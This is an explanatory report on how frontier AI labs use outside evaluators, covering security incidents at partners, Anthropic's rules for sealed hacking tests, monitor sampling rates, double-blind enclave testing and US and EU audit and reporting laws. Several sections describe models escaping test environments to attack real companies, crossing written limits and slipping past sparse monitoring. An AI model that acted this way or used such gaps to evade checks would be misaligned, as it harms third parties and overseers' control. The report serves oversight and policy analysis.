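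Combining insurance with inspection has worked before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 business owners to form an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. It was the beginning of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect many things, including cars and medical devices. Boilers suited this arrangement because they were numerous and similar, and one explosion didn't bankrupt the insurer.

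Insurance might also work for accidents like those in Irregular's tests. If a model enters a company's database, the company can add up its losses and claim them, provided the law makes clear who is liable. After a few such claims, insurers would probably want proof that a test environment had no open internet connection.

Catastrophes are much harder to insure. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, and a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $1 million. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to spend more than about $1 million a year on removing a danger that costs society a hundred times as much. Regulators could require a larger policy, but only up to what insurers can pay.

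Insurers would also compete for the labs' business, and one that demanded an expensive inspection could lose a client to one that didn't. They might also already have ties to the evaluators they hired. Rajiv Dattani, who signed the September letter as a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is also a board member and former chief operating officer of METR.

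## How can partners be kept from becoming a security risk?

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can lose control of what a lab entrusts to it. To use a restricted model, a partner usually needs an API key, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it has permission. Anyone who copies the key can use the model too. The partner may also hold transcripts, release dates and technical details, and the lab doesn't control the partner's laptops, staff or suppliers.

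*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that most evaluators struggle to get a copy of a frontier model's weights. A careless partner is therefore more likely to leak access keys or confidential information than the weights. A lab can cancel a stolen key as soon as it learns of the theft, but it can't take back a training method that a competitor has learned.

Every additional partner adds risk. Suppose each one has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use a restricted model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will do so in a given year is about 40% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but the numbers of partners are realistic, since Project Glasswing alone grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 between April and June 2026.

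### Mythos Preview in a vendor's environment

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview. They gained access on the day Anthropic announced that only selected companies would receive the model. According to The Next Web, the forum's members collect information about unreleased models, and the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that its core systems were affected.

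The known harm is small. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access to it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also benefited from information hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, an AI training startup, so a leak at one supplier helped outsiders get in through another.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes what may be the same case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip in April led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers help produce training data. The contractors had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic says nobody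 took model weights or customer data.

The month and the route through a vendor match Bloomberg's story, but the published accounts don't establish that the two cases are the same. If they are different, outsiders reached the model through Anthropic's suppliers twice in a month. Anthropic contained the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had already lasted two weeks, and Anthropic needed a tip to discover it.

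### METR's two incidents

In March 2026, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that was mistakenly left open to the internet for several days. An attacker stole an API key from the server and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key worked only for public models and the researcher had no access to sensitive material, so as far as METR knows, the attacker got no secrets.

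In February, METR had described security controls that included logins from approved devices, a list of permitted programs and security tests at least once a year, with advice from outside experts. These controls protected METR's own systems, but the researcher had put the key on a server outside them.

METR's staff didn't notice the theft sooner partly because their own tests use models heavily and produce many odd error messages. The credits were also free, so nobody at METR received an alarming bill. METR says it had no way at the time to set a spending limit on this kind of key, though the AI company that supplied the credits could have offered one.

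In early May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. While it investigated, it turned off nearly all its public services and cut off internal access to sensitive data. The hackers had already tried the faulty transcript viewer in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. METR took the vulnerable part of the viewer offline and restored it a few days later, still unaware of the bug. The independent researcher later reported the bug to METR.

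METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and added spending alerts to keys where it can. It considers both incidents near-misses.

### Eleven months without filters

The largest of these failures was Anthropic's own. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. About 50,000 people, most of whom could ask whatever they liked, had around 133 million exchanges with the models on these platforms. The vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of them.

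When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 look for harmful biological content in everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, another 378 came from red-teaming, and the remaining 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clear misuse.

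That apparently leaves almost 350 flagged red-teaming transcripts that no person read. Someone seeking dangerous information would have had good reason to take a red-teaming job, because the work involves asking dangerous questions, and misuse would be hardest to recognise in those transcripts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary on the document, summarises a more reassuring argument that serious help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, and that most of these conversations were short.

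Serious harm seems unlikely. But Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover the feedback platforms, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere. The Next Web notes that no other developer has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

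### What Anthropic has asked of its partners since August

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its pre-release models. It has since resumed them under practices it published on 31 August. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to these practices, and says it follows them too.

By default, a hacking test should run in an isolated environment that connects only to the model, with the API key kept outside. The partner has to confirm this set-up before every evaluation. The partner should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and then try to break out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. It should also confirm that each task has a solution, because an unsolvable task could lead the model to look for a solution elsewhere.

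Partners have to state in the prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Anthropic wants them to write these limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment, since a description may be false. While the test runs, an automated monitor that has been given the limits tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model crosses a limit, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

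The table compares these practices with the known causes of the summer's incidents. The last two rows concern accidents outside Irregular's tests.

| Known cause | Relevant practice | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| An internet connection left open by mistake | Isolation, confirmed before every evaluation | Would probably have prevented all the known incidents in Irregular's tests |
| A prompt that wrongly said there was no internet | Limits written as instructions | Would have applied despite the open connection, though a model can disobey |
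| A fictional company with a real company's name | No rule on names, but a list of permitted targets | Would probably have made the attack on the real company less likely |
| A target the model could not reach | Confirming that the task has a solution | Would have removed one reason to look elsewhere |
| Nobody watching the runs | Live monitoring | Could have ended a run early, months before anyone found it |
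| Unclear rules for using a permitted connection (UK institute) | Written scope | Would have closed an obvious gap, but models had already crossed some written limits |
| An unknown flaw in a sealed environment (OpenAI) | Having the model try to break out first | Might have exposed the flaw |

Isolation provides most of the protection in Irregular's case. The other practices matter if isolation fails or if a test needs the internet. Irregular has also promised to check its fictional names before each run, because someone may register a matching web address after engineers build the test.

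These practices deal with models that get out of a test, and would have done very little about the contractors who got into Anthropic's models in April or the key on the METR researcher's server. Labs could limit such losses with keys that expire quickly, work only from approved machines and stop at a spending limit. Anthropic says it is also preparing practices for partners that use Claude Mythos 5, which runs without safeguards against hacking. But no rule for partners would have fixed the contractor platforms, where Anthropic itself had switched off the filters.

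### Who checks that partners comply?

The partners mostly check themselves. They confirm the isolation, test the environment and run the monitor. When a test of a pre-release model needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic has not named an outside body to inspect the partners' other checks.

Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in August whether anyone had collected network logs from the environments where the incidents happened, and who was responsible for reviewing them. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered. The question of who is responsible also applies to the new practices. A lab and its partner could both truthfully say they use live monitoring even if nobody reads the alerts, because each assumes the other is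 doing it. A contract could prevent this by naming the person at each company who must respond to alerts.

Anthropic could inspect its partners itself, since it has a strong interest in their security. But a lab that judges its evaluators' security could use it as a pretext to drop one whose findings it dislikes. An independent engineer could instead repeat a random sample of the pre-run checks and report the results to both sides. The engineer would need to see the test environment but not the model's answers, so few additional people would learn the lab's secrets.

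### How much does reading a sample catch?

The six harmful runs among the 141,006 in Anthropic's first search show how little a review of sampled transcripts can be expected to find. If a reviewer reads n runs chosen at random, each harmful run has a chance of n/141,006 of being among them. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the six is therefore about

1 − (1 − n/141,006)⁶

| Runs read | Chance of including at least one of the six |
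|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 55,000 | 95% |

Reviewing 55,000 runs at ten minutes each would take about 9,200 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. The 95% is the chance of finding one harmful run, not all of them. Because two of the three incidents involved only one run each, someone who reviewed that many would have about a 13% chance of seeing all three.

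The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful run they read. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one with 55,000 runs falls from 95% to about 73%. Reviewers may not do much better than that. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company's routine monitoring checked 0.2% of one category of traffic, and that the incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all happened in that category. If the monitors had sampled whole runs at that rate, they would have had about a 1.2% chance of picking at least one of the six runs involved. They seem to sample single exchanges instead, so a run of several hundred turns has more chances to be picked. But a single exchange from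 the middle of a hacking exercise may look normal.

Sampling works much better when the problem is common. In the UK institute's accident, models took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs. By the same formula, someone reading 30 of the 122 runs would have had about a 94% chance of seeing at least one of the ten.

When harmful runs are rare, software has to check every run, and people then read what it flags. A monitor that caught all six harmful runs but also raised a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones would flag about 1,416 runs. Fewer than one in 200 of those would be harmful, and reviewers who see that many false alarms may stop paying attention. Irregular has found that ordinary monitors flag almost everything in a hacking test, which suggests that even a 1% false-alarm rate would be hard to achieve. Giving the monitor the test's written limits, as Anthropic asks, should help a great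 deal, because it then only has to check whether an attack is aimed at a permitted target instead of flagging anything that looks like an attack.

### Testing without exchanging secrets

If a lab never gives a partner its secrets, the partner can't lose them. In August 2026, AVERI, the non-profit audit institute, and Google published the results of a trial in which neither side had to show the other its secrets. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, and confidential prompts from AILuminate, a set of safety tests by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed the prompts, which covered subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech.

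Ordinarily the evaluator has to trust the lab with its prompts, or the lab has to trust the evaluator with its weights. AVERI and Google instead sent both to a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its operator can't read it. The trial worked roughly as follows:

1. The enclave's chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running on it. Each side compares this with the fingerprint it expects before sending anything.
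2. Google sends in the model and AVERI sends in its encrypted prompts.
3. Each side reviews the other's code and may hide parts of its own. Ideally, software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whomever they have agreed on.

In a double-blind evaluation of Google's Gemini, AVERI could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see AVERI's prompts or the model's responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, and gave Google a confidential report. MINT Lab notes that the public got no safety score, so the trial demonstrated a method but did not show outsiders how safe Gemini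 is. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test on the same model with its own private prompts.

It was still a real advance, because both sides had something to lose. Neither did in a 2024 demonstration by Anthropic and the UK institute, since the model (GPT-2, by then five years old) and the test questions were already public.

The protection was weaker in practice than designed. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's engineers could not rewrite the model's software to use only openly available parts, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or confirm that it stayed within the approved list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint, so AVERI had to trust Google at the step meant to make trust unnecessary. Nothing suggests that Google abused this position, but an evaluator that suspected a lab of cheating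 would want someone else to do the verification.

The whole test ran on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many machines working together. The chip maker estimated that computing costs rose by less than 5%. The legal agreements and code reviews took much more effort.

Even a perfect enclave would only let an evaluator see how a model responds to secret prompts, not how the lab trained it, whether the lab's monitors work or what its employees are worried about. To learn those things, embedded evaluators will still have to see information they could leak. An evaluator who can't see the weights also needs another way to confirm that the enclave is running the model the public uses, such as comparing the two models' answers to harmless questions.

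For question-and-answer tests, though, the method could prevent a loss like METR's in March. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, so a thief who stole an evaluator's password could not simply use the model for something else. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to be most useful for sensitive tests, such as tests of hacking ability or tests run by governments. A government could use classified questions without showing them to the company.

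### Can a sealed test be realistic?

Irregular reasonably objects that some tests need the internet. Suppose a model completes 40% of attacks when it can look things up online and 25% when it can't. A lab that tested it only offline would underestimate what criminals could do with it, and might release it with safeguards that are too weak.

Some tests that seem to need the internet can run without a live connection. If a model only has to download common tools, as in the UK institute's test, the testers can put copies of those tools inside the sealed environment. If it has to read about known flaws, they can save the relevant pages. A live connection is harder to replace when the model has to find information that nobody chose in advance, because a saved copy contains only what the testers thought of. Finding such information is part of a good attacker's skill.

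Anthropic's practices allow such cases if the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. This seems a reasonable compromise, but the condition is hard to meet. Even the UK institute, with working security monitoring, took three days to notice that models were acting against real targets. A lab that allows an open connection should probably also require fewer runs and a person watching them live. This would make open tests slow and expensive enough that testers would use them only when they had to.

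Written limits can also make a test less realistic, since a criminal won't tell a model to stay within bounds. The loss is small if the limits restrict only which targets the model may attack, not how it attacks them. For example, testers can forbid a model to attack real banks and still learn whether it can break into a simulated one.

### The burden on small evaluators

The practices take time that evaluators often don't have. Irregular usually finishes a set of tests in 48 to 72 hours. Ideally, Anthropic wants partners to spend a long time on break-out attempts before the first run, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. Evaluators could do much of this earlier with an older model, but some of it has to wait for the new model, which may find a way out that the old one missed. Labs that demand these checks should therefore give evaluators more time with the model.

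Security measures also cost money. METR, with $71 million in new commitments, could afford to respond to its incidents by hiring a security lead, planning to add a full-time engineer and getting more help from an outside security company. An evaluator with a budget of $1 million a year would spend a quarter of it on one security specialist who costs $250,000. If every partner has to meet METR's standard, small groups will leave the field, and labs will depend even more on the few firms that remain.

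Labs can avoid some of this by matching the rules to the access each partner has. A group that tests a public model with its safeguards on can't lose much that an ordinary customer couldn't, so Anthropic is right not to apply its practices to customers who use its safeguarded models. A group that needs a model without safeguards for a week could work on the lab's premises or in an environment the lab maintains, although the lab might then be able to see the group's test questions.

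Several evaluators could also share a test environment that a public body pays for and keeps secure. This would give small groups better isolation than they could build alone. But a mistake in that environment would affect everyone who used it, so each evaluator would still have to confirm before every test that the connection was closed.

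## What do laws and voluntary commitments require of outside evaluators?

Anthropic can ask its partners to seal their test environments, but no American law yet requires it. Of the three state laws on frontier AI, only California's SB 53 was in force in early December 2026, and it doesn't require labs to allow outside testing. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits SB 315 requires don't begin until 2028.

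All three laws apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and impose the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that only uses or accesses someone else's model is not a "frontier developer" in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The California and Illinois definitions also cover only companies that train models. A testing firm such as Irregular therefore has no duties under these laws unless it trains a frontier model itself or, in Illinois, carries out a lab's annual audit.

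### What the lab has to do

Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess both those risks and its safeguards. When the developer releases a model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. It could apparently comply by reporting that none were.

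The law has more force once a lab has made a promise, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises an outside hacking test before every release, skipping one could be illegal. The risk of a fine also gives cautious labs a reason to promise less.

Under SB 53, giving a model to an evaluator doesn't count as deploying it, so a lab doesn't have to publish a report on a pre-release model before handing it over with its safeguards off.

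New York's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill would also have required outside auditors and protected whistleblowers, but lawmakers removed both provisions. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can make rules under it.

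Illinois copied most of California's law and added an annual audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the lab has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency and risk reporting, and assesses the lab's internal controls. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. The lab may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

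The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are also entitled to only a redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may find it hard to notice if the lab removes too much.

An Illinois audit mainly checks compliance, so a lab with an undemanding framework could pass easily. But the auditor's assessment of internal controls must cover how the lab's contractors carry them out. An auditor might therefore ask who checks a testing firm's network settings, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular seems to have settled before the 2026 incidents.

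The European Union asks for more outside testing. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) offers one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Because there are so few evaluators, labs may be able to use the second exception often.

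| | In force from | Outside evaluation | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | The lab describes its use of third parties | Protects lab employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as California | No provisions |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Same as California, plus an annual independent audit | Similar to California, plus a change to the state's general whistleblower law |
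| EU code of practice | August 2025; fines under the AI Act possible from August 2026 | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Signatories promise not to retaliate and to inform staff of their policy every year |

### Which whistleblowers do the laws protect?

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Outside evaluators aren't among these recipients, so SB 53 wouldn't protect an OpenAI employee for telling METR about a danger, even if talking to METR was part of the job, although other laws might.

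Illinois's law and California's SB 53 contain the same anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates for the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents Illinois's process as an improvement on California's. California also lets an employee sue over retaliation. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

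It is less clear whether these protections cover a testing firm's own staff. An evaluator working at a lab assesses the risk of critical incidents but is employed by the testing firm, and neither definition of a covered employee mentions such people. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. That could help a testing firm's employee in Illinois, but probably not an engineer in Tel Aviv.

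### Who counts as an independent auditor?

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained during debate that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Lawmakers then tightened the bill, which now requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, though the lab may pay for the audit as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

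The act doesn't define "financial interest". If the term means owning shares, Accenture's business of selling services built on Claude might not stop it from auditing Anthropic. If it includes any arrangement in which one company profits from the other's success, Accenture would be ineligible. The rule also doesn't mention investors who own part of both companies.

California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 together with SB 813, sets a broader independence test and creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to the legislative digest on CalMatters, a registered auditor may not do an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Accenture would find this test much harder to meet. People working on an audit also can't negotiate for a job with the company being audited.

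Illinois also requires auditors to follow accepted auditing standards and cover certain subjects in their reports, but it can fine only labs. Under California's AB 1405, the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the registry and refer it to the attorney general. The law also protects whistleblowers on a registered auditor's staff. However, AB 1405 might not apply to hacking tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft of the companion bill, defines a covered audit as a check of compliance with state law or an assessment against an official safety standard. If AB 1405 uses a similar definition, it would not cover a commissioned test of what a model can do.

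California's SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations, which will assess AI systems and must be independent of the companies they assess. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The committee's draft would have created a state commission to write two levels of safety standard, but the signed law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which will convene working groups. Illinois does require labs to hire auditors, but it leaves open much of what makes a good auditor, which California has begun to define.

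### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, called xAI in other reports.

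The accord describes four layers of control, in which a company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check that the controls work, brings in an outsider to check them too, and has an independent board committee oversee the results. The third layer, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), involves working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

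The accord doesn't define "independent", and the word "evaluator" lets a company choose something less formal than an audit. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it names no common auditor or testing method. It also doesn't specify how much access the evaluator gets or whether the public will see the findings. OpenAI could therefore present its narrow agreements with four assessors as fulfilling the accord.

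The accord has no legal force, imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". State law might provide some indirect enforcement. California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a lab that falsely claimed to have had its controls checked could violate it, but a lab that skipped the checks and said nothing about them would not.

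### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the main proposals, including two that provide for outside checks. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act provides for independent verification but sets no binding federal safety standards, so verifiers might have little to measure a lab against except its own promises. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

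Neither proposal would override stronger state laws. Illinois will let a lab comply with a federal law instead of the state's if state officials find the federal law equivalent, which includes requiring independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

### If a testing firm makes a mistake

Suppose a testing firm leaves an internet connection open, and a lab's pre-release model uses it to enter the systems of a company uninvolved in the test and copy several hundred customer records. Nobody is hurt, but the company spends $300,000 on investigators and repairs.

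California's law would probably not require anyone to report this. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
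- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The $300,000 loss is 0.03% of the threshold for property damage. None of the incidents in Irregular's tests, as the labs have described them, seems to meet the definition either. Illinois uses the same list, and New York shares California's definition of catastrophic risk.

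| | Who would report | To whom | How fast | Does the example count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The lab | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Apparently not |
| New York RAISE Act | The lab | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably not |
| Illinois SB 315 | The lab | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Apparently not |
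| EU code of practice | The lab | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Unclear |
| White House accord | Nobody | Nobody | No deadline | Companies should prevent such accidents but need not report them |

California and Illinois also have a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It is unclear whether European rules would require a report, because the regulator would have to decide whether the theft of a few hundred records was serious enough and whether the rules cover a model that nobody in Europe can use yet.

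Even when an accident is serious enough to report, the report can be delayed because the reporting rules don't cover the firm. Suppose the firm discovers such an accident on 1 March 2028 and tells the lab on 20 March. The lab's deadline would be 23 March in Illinois and 4 April in California. Neither the firm nor the lab would have broken either rule during the first 19 days, unless a court decided that the firm was acting as the lab's agent and that the lab therefore "knew" about the accident when the firm did.

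The firm could report voluntarily, since Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites both developers and members of the public to report incidents. But the firm's contract with the lab might forbid this. SB 53's ban on contracts that silence a lab's covered employees does not extend to companies the lab hires.

The three state laws also don't require the lab to tell the company whose systems the model entered. Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had not noticed the intrusion. But under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that learns of a personal data breach generally has 72 hours to notify its regulator. A business could have to report a break-in caused by a test it never agreed to, even though the firm that caused it had no duty to report anything.

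Lawmakers could correct much of this by requiring the lab or firm running a test to tell the victim and a public authority whenever a model enters a system without permission. The $1 billion threshold suits catastrophes, but an accident that does little damage can still reveal a fault that affects tests of several labs' models.

### Who would pay?

The state AI laws wouldn't compensate the victim. Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's law has no such bar, but only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties. The victim would have to rely on older law, which the Illinois act explicitly leaves intact.

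The victim's most likely claim would be negligence, on the grounds that the firm failed to take reasonable care when it left the connection open. The lab would probably reply that American law doesn't usually hold a company responsible for an independent contractor's carelessness. But the lab is still responsible for its own carelessness, and in Anthropic's case a lawyer could point to the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access and to the records nobody read for months. A court could use the practices Anthropic published in August to help decide what reasonable care requires, but it could also ask for more.

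Many American courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the victim might find it hard to recover the $300,000 if the model damaged no physical property. Computer-crime law is a poor fit too, because the main federal offence requires intentional access to a system, and the people running the test believed it was a simulation.

The lab and the firm can agree in their contract which of them ultimately bears the cost, but they can't waive a third party's right to sue. The public doesn't know what Irregular's contracts provide. No court seems to have decided a case of this kind, so lawyers can only guess how a judge would divide liability.

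The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The victim could then claim damages from the lab without proving which company left the connection open, and the lab could try to recover the money from the testing firm. That seems fair to a victim who can't see the contract or the logs. Liability would also give labs a strong reason to inspect a testing firm's set-up. But a lab might demand that the firm cover all such losses, which a company of 45 people may be unable to afford.

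### Private auditors, government examiners or voluntary practice?

Supporters of licensed private evaluators want to combine the expertise of firms and non-profits with a binding duty on labs to be evaluated. Anthropic, which in 2024 wanted industry and government to develop testing gradually, had moved towards this position by June 2026, when it proposed binding rules. The California committee quotes Amodei comparing AI models to aircraft and arguing that the authorities should block the release of models that fail testing. Anthropic's framework would give developers six months to engage a qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report and judge whether its redactions were appropriate. Licensing also lets the state revoke the licence of an evaluator that is careless or too deferential to labs.

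But licensing auditors doesn't create the standards they need. TechNet, a technology industry group with an interest in weaker rules, rightly objected that Illinois would require private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist yet for judging whether a model would resist human control. Auditors can already check narrower claims, such as whether a lab ran the tests it promised. A law that began with those claims would rely less on auditors' judgement than one that required them to decide whether a model is safe.

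Like the existing institutes, government examiners would not depend on lab fees. A law could also let them enter a lab without its consent and stop a dangerous release. If a lab and a private evaluator disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release, an elected government has a better claim to decide than either.

However, an executive agency may have its own interests. The government buys AI models, wants American companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, and may have a political quarrel with a lab. An examiner might clear a model too readily if superiors want to use it for hacking, or find reasons to delay it if they dislike its developer. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted the leading outside evaluators because they saw them as ideological, and that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". A future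 administration could have the opposite prejudice. The California and Illinois laws already make an exception for the government, since neither counts a risk from lawful federal activity as catastrophic.

Secrecy makes such bias harder to detect. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the federal framework for reviewing models was not public. A government may have to hide the details of a test for biological weapons, but it can publish who decides, on what grounds and by what deadline. An agency would be safer than a team that answers to the White House if the president couldn't dismiss its head at will and a court could review its decisions.

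Voluntary practice can move faster than legislation. METR had employee-level access at Anthropic about five weeks after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. Illinois signed its law in July 2026, but the first audits under it can't begin until 2028. National Law Review adds that detailed technical rules could soon be out of date. Labs and evaluators can also try arrangements that no legislature would have thought of, and drop those that fail.

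A lab can also drop voluntary measures that work. The company with the most to hide has the most reason to refuse an evaluator or limit its scope, and a careful lab that accepts delays may lose customers to one that doesn't. The accord says "it may make sense to codify" its steps in law. A law that set only minimum requirements, such as access to internal records and the right to publish an unfavourable conclusion, would still let labs and evaluators experiment with more ambitious arrangements.
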